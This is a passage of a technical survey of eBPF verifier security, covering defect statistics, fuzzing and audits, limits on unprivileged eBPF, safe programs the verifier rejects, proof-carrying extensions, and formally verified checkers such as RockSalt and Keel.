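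Chen and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, looks at eBPF as a whole. They gathered 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025 and kept 2,766 after removing duplicates and unrelated cases. Of these, 2,439 are changes to the kernel's code that fixed something, 197 come from the CVE catalogue, and 130 come from syzbot, a service that tests the kernel automatically. They sorted the defects by where they occurred:

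| Part of eBPF | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (the kernel functions and data structures that loaded programs use) | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| Just-in-time compilers | 222 | 8% |
| Official tools outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

A chart in the same paper gives lower counts for every part, but in similar proportions.

Chen and colleagues also examined 642 of the defects to find their causes. The largest group, with 135, was mistakes in coordinating code that runs at the same time. In CVE-2023-0160, for instance, a function that deletes an entry from a map took a lock but left hardware interrupts on. An interrupt could arrive while the function held the lock, and two processors could then each wait forever for a lock that the other held. The function's developers had not allowed for eBPF programs calling it from inside an interrupt. The verifier could not have caught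 this because it doesn't track the order in which different processors take locks.

Of the 114 verifier defects in this sample, 59 were errors in reasoning about ranges or pointer types, and 21 involved merging or pruning states or modifying programs after the check. The compilers also had bugs in which a rule was applied where it didn't hold. On the LoongArch processor, the compiler copied a return value from one register to another after every call. The copy was necessary after calls to kernel functions, but after a call within the eBPF program it overwrote the correct result. One of the kernel's tests exposed the flaw by crashing the machine.

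Most of the records are repairs, so the figures depend on what people noticed and decided to fix. A runtime mistake often crashes the kernel or sets off a warning, while a verifier bug that lets unsafe programs through usually has no visible effect until someone writes a program that exploits it. The verifier's real share may therefore be higher than 19%. A problem that took several changes to fix may also be counted more than once, and a simple crash counts as much as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

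A verifier defect can also do more damage than an average runtime defect. The deadlock in CVE-2023-0160 can freeze a computer, but the program still can't write to memory that the verifier has forbidden. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program that an attacker designed to exploit a defect, that program may be able to write there. Some runtime defects are just as dangerous, particularly those where the kernel keeps using memory it has already released, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell which part of eBPF is riskiest.

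### Fuzzers, auditors and language models

Chen and colleagues tested how well Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, finds eBPF defects by running it on Linux 5.10 for 72 hours. Syzkaller ran about 140 million inputs and kept the 4,165 that reached new code. Only 642 of those tried to load an eBPF program, and the verifier accepted 368. More than 90% of the 642 used one of just two program types. The run reached 47% of the code in the verifier's main file but found no flaws in the verifier or the compiler. It produced three kinds of crash, all caused by the same mistake in the ring buffer, which programs use to pass data out of the kernel.

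The study lists 514 known defects for that version of Linux. Three days of testing couldn't reasonably be expected to find most of them. It found none in the verifier because a fuzzer detects bugs through crashes, and a wrong range in the verifier's records doesn't cause a crash.

Two specialised fuzzers each solve part of the problem. Google's Buzzer looks for cases where the verifier's range for a number is wrong, but it covers only one program type, one type of map and a few kernel functions. BRF generates complete C programs and compiles them, so more of them pass the verifier and test the runtime. syzbot runs Syzkaller continuously, and its *Monthly bpf report* for February 2026 lists 318 eBPF problems as fixed and 25 as open. The first open problem on the list, with 16,793 occurrences, is a warning from the verifier's check for contradictory ranges. Such a check lets the fuzzer detect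 a problem before any memory access goes wrong.

Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* describes a project, funded by the eBPF Foundation (part of the Linux Foundation), to extend the kernel's memory-error detector to compiled eBPF programs. If the verifier accepted an unsafe program during a test, the detector could then report the bad access even if nothing crashed.

The foundation has also hired people to read the code. Brown (2024), in *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*, announced ControlPlane's guide to deploying eBPF safely and NCC Group's audit of the verifier. NCC's Nathaniel Theis found a false acceptance in a feature only a few months old. The verifier had begun to record when one register was a fixed amount larger than another, so that a test on one would also narrow the range of the other. But it did not record whether the program had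 used 32-bit or 64-bit addition. Adding 1 to 2^32 − 1 gives 0 with 32-bit addition and 2^32 with 64-bit addition, so the verifier's range could be wrong.

Kernel developers fixed this in October 2024, but another bug later emerged in the same feature. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* describes how the verifier matched such linked registers inconsistently when comparing saved states, so it could skip a path it should have checked.

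STAR Labs, a security company, later reviewed the compilers and the assumptions they share with the verifier. Mulligan reports 14 findings, eight of them high-risk, including ways to bypass the verifier, leaks of kernel memory and a timing error that could corrupt memory. The reviewers found no vulnerabilities in the x86-64, ARM64 or RISC-V compilers themselves. This is encouraging, especially after Cranelift's record in 2026. Mulligan concludes that eBPF's security depends at least as much on the verifier as on the compilers. The review contains little about the runtime, which was not its main subject.

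Language models now also produce many bug reports, and their quality varies widely. In July 2025 someone sent the kernel's security team a list of 11 supposed eBPF vulnerabilities, with success rates for the exploits. The maintainers concluded that none was a security problem. Solar Designer (2025), who had forwarded the report to a public mailing list, later suspected that an AI model had written it. A year later, in *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, Starovoitov (2026) complained that three out of four AI-generated eBPF patches were wrong and said maintainers would ignore any that came without a program to reproduce the bug.

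By then, security reports for the kernel as a whole had become much better. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them, said that five to ten were arriving each day and that most were correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is compatible with Starovoitov's complaint, which was about patches, and many of the bugs they addressed were real but almost impossible to trigger.

### How Linux closed eBPF

Since 2016, the Linux kernel has had a switch for unprivileged eBPF. It has three settings, according to the kernel documentation quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *Linux kernel*. At 0, ordinary users may load programs. Both 1 and 2 allow only privileged users to load them, but an administrator can change 2 later, while reversing 1 requires restarting the machine.

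Developers made it easier to grant privileged users access to eBPF. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate privileges called capabilities. Most uses of eBPF once required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is so broad that it is close to full root access. In 2020, Linux 5.8 added a narrower capability, CAP_BPF. A tool with CAP_BPF and one other capability can load tracing or networking programs without having the rest of root's powers.

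In 2021 developers added a build option that starts the machine with the switch set to 2, and later that year they turned the option on by default. According to its help text, unprivileged eBPF could help an attacker exploit speculative execution on some processors to read secret data.

Starovoitov gave the same reason in the 2023 talk that Edge reports. Horn had used eBPF in his 2017 demonstration of Spectre, an attack that exploits speculative execution. The eBPF developers extended the verifier to guard against it, but new variants kept appearing. Nobody used one of the two program types open to ordinary users, and Starovoitov thought only a handful of people needed either. He and his colleagues decided that keeping eBPF open to ordinary users wasn't worth the continued work.

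Ubuntu's developers put more weight on the record of bugs. When they turned unprivileged eBPF off in older releases in March 2022, Cascardo wrote in *Disable unprivileged BPF by default* that "a lot of security issues have been uncovered over the years". Both explanations are probably true. So few people used the feature that its benefits hardly justified even an occasional takeover of the kernel. In August 2025, Solar Designer asked the Linux distributions on a private security list whether any still left unprivileged eBPF on by default, and none replied that they did.

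### A guard against mistakes

Most people who load eBPF programs today are administrators, or engineers whose tools run with an administrator's privileges. They rarely want to attack their own kernel, but they make mistakes, and the verifier stops many of those from crashing it. Native Client's validator had to withstand attacks from anyone who could publish a web page. On most machines, the eBPF verifier no longer has to withstand attacks from strangers, so a bug that lets it accept an unsafe program is less urgent. Red Hat rated CVE-2026-53081 only moderate because its systems restrict eBPF to root.

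Starovoitov thinks people still judge the verifier by the wrong standard. He compares CAP_BPF with the privilege to load kernel modules, which are C code that runs in the kernel without that check. Anyone who can load a module can already crash the machine, so he thinks occasional crashes from verifier bugs are to be expected. Yet every verifier bug gets a CVE number, and users then rush to patch older kernels. He would rather developers wrote modules as eBPF programs, since the verifier would catch many of their bugs.

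His comparison works well for root, who can load a module anyway. It works less well for CAP_BPF, because developers created that privilege to let a tool use eBPF without all of root's powers. A tool that can exploit a verifier flaw may gain those powers. A reader replied under Edge's article, "Either the eBPF verifier is a security boundary or it isn't". The reader argued that if it isn't, a locked-down kernel should refuse eBPF programs it can't authenticate, just as it refuses unsigned modules. In February 2026, another reader on LWN (2026) was still asking whether the developers intended the verifier to be a security boundary.

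The question matters most on servers that several customers or teams share. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that CAP_BPF does not limit which kernel hooks a program may use. An attacker who breaks into a monitoring tool with this privilege could load their own programs, and the verifier would again have to check hostile code.

Some engineers want to restrict loading further. On 31 December 2025, Maciej Żenczykowski of Google proposed a way to block program loading altogether, in a patch titled *'fix' for undefined future potential exploits of BPF_PROG_LOAD*. He called the verifier "an amazing but very complex piece of logic" and thought it unrealistic to expect it ever to be completely secure. He couldn't use the existing switch because it also stops programs from creating maps. Starovoitov replied in January 2026 that this was deliberate, since maps had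 had bugs too, although loading programs exposed more code to attack.

Linux still accepts programs from ordinary users in classic BPF, eBPF's much simpler predecessor. These programs can filter network packets and restrict which system calls the users' own programs can make. Classic BPF has no pointers, and its jumps only go forwards. Its checker mainly confirms that each instruction is valid, that jumps stay inside the program, and that the program doesn't read any of its 16 memory slots before writing to it. The checker doesn't have to work out the range of any value, a task that led to many of the eBPF verifier's flaws.

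## How many safe programs does a cautious checker turn away?

The flaws in the eBPF verifier let some unsafe programs into the kernel, but eBPF developers usually run into the opposite error, in which the verifier rejects a safe program.

Native Client and WebAssembly seldom reject safe programs. Their validators accept nearly any program once its author recompiles it, unless it needs something the policy forbids, such as calling the operating system directly. Masks, bounds checks and guard regions handle bad addresses while the program runs.

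The eBPF verifier has to prove more before a program runs than a WebAssembly validator does. A WebAssembly module that writes past the end of an array damages only its own memory, but an eBPF program holds pointers to packets, map entries and other kernel data, so the verifier must check that each access stays inside the right object. It must also be sure that the program finishes, because one that ran forever would hang part of the kernel, whereas a browser can stop a WebAssembly module that runs too long.

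### Loops and the instruction limit

A program without loops always finishes, and for almost five years Linux accepted no others:

| Linux version | Released | What the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 | December 2014 | Programs of up to 4,096 instructions, without loops |
| 5.2 | July 2019 | Programs that it could check by analysing at most one million instructions |
| 5.3 | September 2019 | Loops that it could follow to the end within that limit |
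| 5.17 | March 2022 | Loops run by a kernel function, bpf_loop, which calls part of the program a set number of times |
| 6.4 | June 2023 | Loops written in the ordinary way around an iterator, a kernel object that supplies one item at a time and eventually runs out |

Before Linux 5.3, programmers had the compiler unroll each loop, writing out its body once for every pass. A loop of 50 instructions with 100 passes became 5,000 instructions, which exceeded the early limit. In the last versions before 5.2, the verifier also rejected a program after analysing 131,072 instructions, counting an instruction again each time it appeared on another path. The limit of one million applies only to privileged users. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the limit for other users is still 4,096.

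Loops can quickly use up the verifier's million-instruction limit. Suppose a program reads each of the 1,500 bytes in a packet, counts the commas, and later uses the count as an array index. After ten bytes the count could be anything from 0 to 10, and the verifier tracks each value separately because the array access depends on it. Over the whole packet there are about 1,500² / 2, or 1.1 million, combinations of position and count. If each pass through the loop takes ten instructions, the verifier would have to analyse 11 million instructions, although the program runs only about 15,000.

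BMC answers requests to the Memcached caching system from inside the kernel. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that BMC's loops over packet contents were too complex for the verifier, even though they checked their bounds correctly. BMC's developers had to restrict how much data it could handle, and they split what were logically two programs into seven.

With bpf_loop and iterators, the kernel guarantees that the loop ends, so the verifier doesn't have to count passes. It stops checking the loop once a pass produces only states that earlier passes covered. A value that keeps growing can prevent the verifier from reaching that point. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *session timetable* (2025) for 11 December lists a talk by Zingerman on how the verifier handles loops and what to do about it.

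### Two stack traces in one buffer

Many rejections have nothing to do with loops. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that stores two stack traces, which are lists of the functions running at a given moment, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
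```

The kernel function bpf_get_stack writes at most the number of bytes it is given and returns the number it wrote, or a negative error code. The program calls it once for the user program's trace, then again for the kernel's trace, which goes into whatever space remains. The second trace can never run past byte 800:

| Length of first trace | Second trace starts at | Space allowed for it | Latest possible end |
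|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Verifier's range: 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 1,600 |

The verifier keeps a range for each register, but here it does not record that one register depends on the other. It computes [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600] and rejects the program, because byte 1,600 would be far outside the buffer. The program can never reach that byte, because the first trace would have to be both 800 bytes long and empty.

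Sun and Su's *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof* gives an earlier version of the example and also a simple workaround, doubling the size of the buffer. The verifier then accepts the program, which never uses the second half of the buffer.

### Correct source, rejected bytecode

The compiler may turn code that the verifier would accept into code that it rejects. Jia and colleagues describe a case from Cilium. One field of the context is declared as a 32-bit number but stands for a pointer to the packet, and the verifier treats it as a pointer. The compiler copied the field with a 32-bit instruction, as C allows. The verifier then treated the copy as a plain number and rejected the program for using it as an address. Cilium's developers had to write that one access in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it.

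Turning off compiler optimisation doesn't stop the verifier from rejecting safe programs. According to Jia and colleagues, many eBPF programs pass only when compiled at optimisation level -O2, because the verifier is built to handle the kind of code that level produces.

*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a patch series, gives another example, in which bytecode shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, copying its sign into every bit. The result is 0 or −1, and a bitwise AND with −134 turns that into 0 or −134. Compilers can use this trick to choose between success and an error code without a branch. The program then makes a forbidden read of a register it has never written to, but only if the result is −136, which can't happen. The verifier tracked the result as a tristate number, with each bit separately unknown. This representation allows −136, so the verifier followed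 the impossible path and rejected the program.

By April 2026 the verifier could track 0 and −1 separately in such code, which avoids the false rejection in this case. But that feature contained a flaw, CVE-2026-31413, that let the verifier accept unsafe programs.

A program that loads on one kernel version may fail on another. LWN reports that changes to the verifier are among the things that frustrate users most, and describes a plan to ship the verifier as a separate module so that an administrator could update it without replacing the whole kernel.

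### Counting the rejections

Nobody seems to have measured what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects. Developers usually rewrite a rejected program until it loads, and the rejected version disappears. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of these rewrites.

Jia and colleagues searched the change histories of Cilium and two other eBPF projects, Aya and Katran. They found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected a program, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. Adding two problems reported by other research projects, including BMC, they sorted the workarounds as follows:

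| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split a program up or simplified it to fit the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Coaxed the compiler into producing code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewrote code to help the verifier keep track of a value | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote standard functions for copying and filling memory | 1 |

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) seem at first to reach a much more favourable result in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They collected 936 reports from programmers' forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on Linux 6.15. They attribute 191 of these, or 81%, to bugs in the program. In the other 44, they found the source code correct and attribute the rejection to the compiler (18 cases), the way the machine was set up (14) or the verifier (12).

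But they classified each case by where the repair was made. If a developer rewrote a safe program to satisfy the verifier, the case would apparently count as a program bug, and most of the workarounds that Jia and colleagues found were of this kind. The kernel's tests also include programs that are wrong on purpose, to confirm that the verifier rejects them. The 81% therefore probably overestimates how often a rejection is deserved. The study is better evidence of another problem, the time it takes to find out what went wrong. The same error message can have up to nine causes, and the language models that Zheng and colleagues tried repaired at most 37% of the programs at the first attempt when given only the verifier's log.

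A strict verifier can also make the kernel less safe. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that when developers can't express something in eBPF, they add a kernel function to do it. The verifier doesn't check that function's code, so the risk moves from the checked program to the host interface.

### Tracking relations between registers

One remedy is to give the verifier a richer abstract interpretation. In 2019, Elazar Gershuni, Nadav Amit and colleagues published PREVAIL, a verifier that uses zones, which record the largest possible difference between two variables. Suppose a program tests that i is less than n, and only later that n is at most 64. A verifier that tracks only a separate range for each variable then limits n but leaves i almost unlimited, because n had no useful limit when the program compared i with it. A zone records that i − n is at most −1, so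 the verifier can work out that i is at most 63.

PREVAIL also merges the states of paths that meet, instead of following each path to the end. This lets it analyse a loop without counting the iterations, but merging may discard information about which values occur together. The analysis can still fail on a loop whose end depends on the data.

A checker that used only zones would still reject the program with the two stack traces, because the fixed quantity there is the sum of two variables, which zones can't record. Octagons can also record sums, but they need more computation. Cai and colleagues consider all such methods too slow and too large for the Linux kernel, and Microsoft runs PREVAIL outside the Windows kernel. The whole analyser is part of the trusted base wherever it runs.

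### Sending the kernel a proof

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich went back to Necula and Lee's idea of proof-carrying code, but only for the points where the ordinary verifier gets stuck. Their eBPF Certificate Framework (2025) handles the two stack traces like this:

1. The verifier reaches the second call and can't show that the write stays inside the buffer. It looks back along the path for the instructions that determined the address and the length.
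2. It writes down exactly what those instructions compute, without reducing anything to a range. If s is the length of the first trace, then 0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and the second trace ends at s + (800 − s) at the latest.
3. It pauses and passes a formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel. The formula states that s is between 0 and 800 and that the second trace can end after byte 800.
4. That program runs cvc5, an automatic theorem prover, which looks for a proof that no value of s makes the formula true.
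5. The kernel checks the proof one step at a time and, if it is valid, continues from where it stopped.

The proof for this example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Its central argument is one line of algebra, s + (800 − s) = 800, and 20 of the steps only handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. cvc5 used 715 steps for the impossible −136.

According to Sun, provers like cvc5 have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't have to trust them. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines. The largest proof in Sun's tests was 8.4 MB and took under three seconds to check.

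Sun reported that the framework recovered 403 of 512 rejected programs. Starovoitov was not yet convinced, and asked how many distinct gaps in the verifier the collection represented, since many of its roughly 1,500 files failed in similar ways. Sun explained that the 1,588 files included the same source compiled with different settings, and that he had counted two files separately only if the verifier analysed a different number of instructions or states. He had not fully classified the causes. Cai and colleagues later found that 1,226 of all 1,588 files (77%) loaded, compared with 79% of Sun's 512. Removing duplicates therefore makes little difference to the success rate, but a few common patterns could still account for many of the recovered programs.

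Proof-Carrying BPF (2026), by Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte, produces the proofs when the programmer compiles the program. A copy of the verifier runs alongside the compiler, finds where the kernel's verifier will need a proof, and stores the proofs in the program's file. The machine that loads the program then needs no theorem prover. The drawback is probably that the copy must match the kernel's verifier closely, since a different version may be unable to verify some other part of the program without a proof that isn't in the file.

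Both systems add the proof checker and the code that builds the formulas to the trusted base, which still includes the existing verifier. Sun argues that the checker is much easier to maintain than the verifier because its 50 rules are independent, so a new rule can't break an old one, whereas a new verifier feature may affect pruning, branches and every instruction. Individual rules can still be wrong, however, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. Sun proposed the framework for Linux in November 2025, but a year later Cai and colleagues still had to add it to their test kernel as a set of patches.

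Neither system does much about programs that exceed the verifier's limits, the most common problem in Jia and colleagues' table. A proof can show that a path is impossible, but the verifier still has to follow all the possible ones. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that may help more. Its certificates include loop invariants, so the kernel checks each loop once instead of once per iteration. So far it handles only part of eBPF. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, the programmer annotates the source code, and a special compiler carries the annotations through to the bytecode for a small checker to confirm.

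An earlier paper, *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021), proposed replacing the verifier's analysis with general proofs, which had to cover everything. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs turned out to be very large and the project ended.

### Leaving more to run time

Jia and colleagues' own system, Rex, has no verifier. Programmers write kernel extensions in Rust, and Rex forbids the parts of the language that bypass its memory-safety rules. Where the compiler can't establish that an array access is in bounds, it inserts a check. If the check fails, Rex stops the extension, releases any locks or other kernel resources it holds, and removes it from the kernel. A timer stops extensions that run for too long, so loops need no analysis. The kernel therefore has no instruction limit to enforce, and no separate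 verifier can reject a program because it can't analyze the compiler's output.

In exchange, the trusted base grows to include the Rust compiler, Rex's runtime and its library of kernel functions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler is larger than the eBPF verifier, and nothing checks its output. They consider this acceptable because only administrators load such programs. Rex is meant to catch those administrators' mistakes, and it would be poorly suited to running a stranger's code.

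*Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, 2024) presents KFlex, from the Swiss university EPFL, as a way to combine flexibility with speed. KFlex keeps the verifier but requires it to prove less. The verifier still checks every use of kernel data and kernel functions. For the extension's own memory, KFlex uses software fault isolation, omitting the inserted instructions where the verifier's ranges already show that an address is safe. KFlex also places a cancellation point in each loop, where the kernel can stop a program that runs too long. The verifier works out beforehand which resources the program will hold at that point, so that the kernel can release them.

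With KFlex, the trusted base includes both the verifier and the code that inserts these protections and cleans up after a cancelled program. The verifier still checks the bytecode the compiler produces, so it can reject programs for the reasons that troubled Cilium's developers. But KFlex works with existing eBPF programs and needs neither a new language nor a theorem prover. RS3Lab, the EPFL group behind it, reports that Linux has adopted several of KFlex's mechanisms.

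## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

Short checkers can have serious bugs, as Native Client's first validator did. The proof published with it covered the seven rules but not the C code that applied them. McCamant and Morrisett's proof for PittSFIeld likewise covered the rules, for seven x86 instructions, but not the checker. *RockSalt*, by Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012), reports that Joshua Kroll and Drew Dean later found several bugs in the decoder.

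A proof must show that the checker's code does what its rules require. Researchers have proved this for a Native Client validator, Lightweight Fault Isolation's checker and a checker of eBPF certificates. Others have proved parts of a WebAssembly compiler and the eBPF verifier correct.

### RockSalt

RockSalt is a replacement for Native Client's 32-bit validator. Google's version mixes the code that decodes instructions with the code that enforces the rules, so it is hard to tell which instructions it permits. Morrisett and colleagues instead described the permitted byte sequences as three patterns: ordinary instructions that don't jump, direct jumps, and the masked pair that Native Client requires for indirect jumps. A program turns each pattern into a table. The checker starts in the first row and, for each byte of code, looks up which row to move to next, until it reaches a row marked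 "accept" or "reject". The largest table has 61 rows.

For example, the masked jump through the register eax consists of the five bytes 83 e0 e0 ff e0:

| Byte | What the bytes so far mean |
|---|---|
| 83 | Some arithmetic instruction with a one-byte constant |
| e0 | An AND on eax |
| e0 | An AND of eax with 0xffffffe0, which is the right mask |
| ff | The mask, then possibly a jump or call |
| e0 | The mask, then a jump through eax: accept |

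If the last byte were e3, the jump would go through ebx, which the program has not masked, and the table would reject it. The table would also reject 10, which makes the instruction a call to an address stored in memory. Google's validator mistakenly accepted such calls in 2008. In both cases the checker then tries the other two tables. The mask alone passes as an ordinary instruction, but no table accepts the jump or call that follows, so the checker rejects the program.

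The rest of the checker resembles Google's. Every direct jump must go to the start of a match, and a match must start at every multiple of 32.

Morrisett and colleagues needed a precise description of the x86 processor to prove the checker correct, and nobody had written one for the instructions that Native Client permits. They wrote one in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their model decodes more than 130 instructions, using patterns copied from the tables in Intel's manual, and defines what more than 70 of them do. They proved that if the checker accepts a program, the program never changes its code or its segment registers, so it stays inside its own memory. The proof follows the program one instruction at a time. After each instruction, the processor is either at the start of another match or between a mask and its jump, and the jump then takes it to the start of a match.

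The theorem is useful only if the model behaves like a real processor. Morrisett and colleagues turned the model into a simulator, ran the same programs on it and on an Intel chip, and compared the registers after every instruction. They compared more than 10 million instructions in about 60 hours using small random C programs. Compilers rarely or never produce some encodings, so they also generated random instructions directly from the model's patterns.

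The C programs did not expose one mistake, which the group found while attempting a proof. They had flipped one bit in a rare encoding of the move instruction, so it overlapped with another instruction's encoding. As a result, they could not prove that no sequence of bytes stood for two different instructions.

The proof covers about 80 lines of checker code written in Coq's own language. Coq can convert such code to OCaml automatically, but then the OCaml compiler and runtime would join the trusted base. Morrisett and colleagues instead translated the checker by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, which the proof doesn't cover. They tested the C version against Google's validator on hand-made unsafe programs, 21 benchmarks and more than 2,000 random programs, and the two always agreed.

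RockSalt was also fast. It checked a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C in 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for Google's validator. An earlier verified checker for ARM took about two and a half hours on a program of 300 instructions because it had to construct a new proof for each program. RockSalt's proof is completed in advance, so checking a program only requires looking up its bytes in tables.

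The model had no floating-point instructions, so RockSalt could not yet replace Google's validator in Chrome. The model also left out interrupts, page tables and programs that run on several processors at once.

### Lightweight Fault Isolation

RockSalt took 5,000 lines of definitions and 10,000 lines of proof. For Lightweight Fault Isolation, Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote about 20 lines by hand and left the rest to an SMT solver, a program that tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

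This was possible because the checker accepts or rejects each instruction separately, and every ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them. For each instruction it accepted, they took the exact effect from Arm's machine-readable specification and used the solver to search for a starting state in which the instruction would break out of the sandbox.

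The 20 lines state an invariant, which must hold before and after every instruction. In the layout with the widest guard regions, it requires four things:

- x21 holds the sandbox's starting address.
- x18 and the stack pointer are in the sandbox or at most 128 MB outside it.
- The next instruction to run is inside the sandbox.
- The register for return addresses points into the sandbox or to one of three permitted runtime calls.

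The 128 MB margin is there because of instructions like this one:

```
ldr x0, [sp], #-8
```

The instruction reads from the address in the stack pointer and then lowers the pointer by 8. If the pointer was at the start of the sandbox, it is now 8 bytes outside, which the invariant allows. If the program runs the instruction again, the read hits unmapped memory and the program stops, so repeating the instruction can't move the pointer any further out. MiSFIT's stack pointer could keep moving out because it could be changed without a memory access.

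Sotoudeh and Yedidia also had to deal with a gap in Arm's rules. A write can straddle the boundary between an unmapped page and the host's memory, and they found no firm guarantee that the processor stops the program before changing the host's memory. They therefore proved that accepted programs are safe even if the processor always stops them too late.

The computation took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of the system's two memory layouts. It found no bugs in the checker, though earlier versions of the checker had accepted unsafe programs. It also revealed errors and omissions in the written specification. One omission was what the runtime must guarantee about memory around the first and last sandboxes, which could matter if someone else wrote a runtime from the specification.

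Sotoudeh and Yedidia's method has an advantage over RockSalt's because they ran the checker itself on every possible instruction, so they didn't need to trust a hand translation of it. But they still assumed that the runtime and Arm's specification were correct, and they disabled the parts of the specification for atomic instructions because those parts caused errors in their tools. The method also doesn't yet work for x86-64, where the checker has to recognise sequences of several instructions and there are too many sequences to try one by one.

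### Keel

The proof checker in Sun and Su's eBPF Certificate Framework is a harder case. It has about 5,000 lines of C, and an attacker can send it any certificate at all. Cai and colleagues wrote an exact specification of it for Lean, another program that checks proofs, and found 13 bugs along the way:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without any check | 1 | The checker accepts y + 1 = y |
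| Rules that can prove something false | 6 | A rule ignores the order in which two numbers' bits are joined, which makes 256 equal to 1 |
| Missing checks on a step's inputs | 4 | A reference to a term that doesn't exist crashes the kernel |
| Faulty memory accesses | 2 | The checker allows 128 entries in an array that has room for 64 |

The unchecked steps included basic ones, such as simplifying sums. The proof about the two stack traces needs such a step to show that s + (800 − s) = 800. The checker wrote a warning to its log and recorded the equation as true without doing the algebra. In the programs that Sun and Su had used to evaluate their framework, 7.2% of all proof steps went unchecked.

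Cai and colleagues found only two of the bugs because a proof failed. They found six by comparing the C code with their specification, two by fuzzing, and three by a combination of both. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing down exactly what each rule should do, before anyone had proved the rule sound.

#### A rule that fails in 8 bits

One of the two failed proofs concerned a rule about products with a common factor. It replaces the comparison y × a < x × a with three conditions that are easier to work with:

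1. y and x are different.
2. a is not zero.
3. "y < x" and "a > 0" are both true or both false.

For ordinary whole numbers, this is correct. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the order of y and x, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. But a signed 8-bit number can only be between −128 and 127, and larger results wrap around. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the two sides of the rule no longer agree:

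| | Whole numbers | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| y × a | 128 | −128 |
| x × a | 0 | 0 |
| Is y × a < x × a? | No | Yes |
| Do the three conditions hold? | No, because 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true | No, for the same reason |

The rule's designers had allowed for this by widening the numbers before multiplying them. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers always fits in 16 bits. But the checker never confirmed that a certificate widened the numbers enough, so a certificate could widen them by zero bits. Keel, the replacement checker written by Cai and colleagues, adds the missing condition.

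A proof can derive anything from one false statement. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that uses this rule to "refute" any formula the kernel checks, including one that is always true. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a bounds check. The group confirmed that a test kernel with the old checker accepted forged certificates. Linux has not adopted the framework, so ordinary machines were never exposed.

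#### What Keel guarantees

Keel accepts a certificate only if the kernel's formula can't be true. Keel never accesses memory it shouldn't, and it frees all the memory it allocates. Its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with a small, crafted certificate. These guarantees hold for any certificate, even if the kernel runs out of memory during the check.

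Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved it sound. They then rewrote it in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean, and proved that this version accepts only what the first accepts. A 268-line program prints the second version as ordinary C for the kernel, a step that RockSalt had to do by hand.

To enforce its time limit, Keel starts with a work budget based on the size of the input. Before any step whose length depends on the certificate, it subtracts the amount of work the step will take, and it rejects the certificate if the budget runs out. This made the proof much simpler, because Cai and colleagues didn't have to show that the checker's data structures are always fast. Even in the worst case, the budget stops the check. None of the valid certificates they tried used up the budget.

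The result is 6,616 lines of C, compared with 5,535 for the old checker. The proofs that this C code matches the Lean version and that its running time is bounded take up about 65,000 lines, and AI tools helped write them. Adding a rule of the kind that failed above takes far less work, because those rules are in a table in Keel, each with its own short proof. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules with 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function.

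Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces overall, and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates. The old checker could store the same expression many times, so it had to compare two expressions piece by piece to tell whether they were equal. Keel stores each expression once, so it only has to compare two index numbers. It needs more memory, typically 13 KB instead of 10 KB.

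The trusted base still includes the C compiler, the 268-line printer, and the descriptions of C and of the kernel functions that Keel calls. To test these, Cai and colleagues ran Keel on 64 million altered certificates, and it never crashed or leaked memory. The largest trusted part is the eBPF verifier, which produces the formula. If the verifier gets the formula wrong, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Necula and Lee's system had the same weakness.

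### Cranelift's outdated model

Wasmtime's developers change its compiler, Cranelift, all the time, and a proof about one version does not cover the next. The proofs concern instruction selection, the stage where the compiler replaces each operation in its internal language with machine instructions. Cranelift does this with a long list of rules, and a bug in one of them can let a module escape its sandbox.

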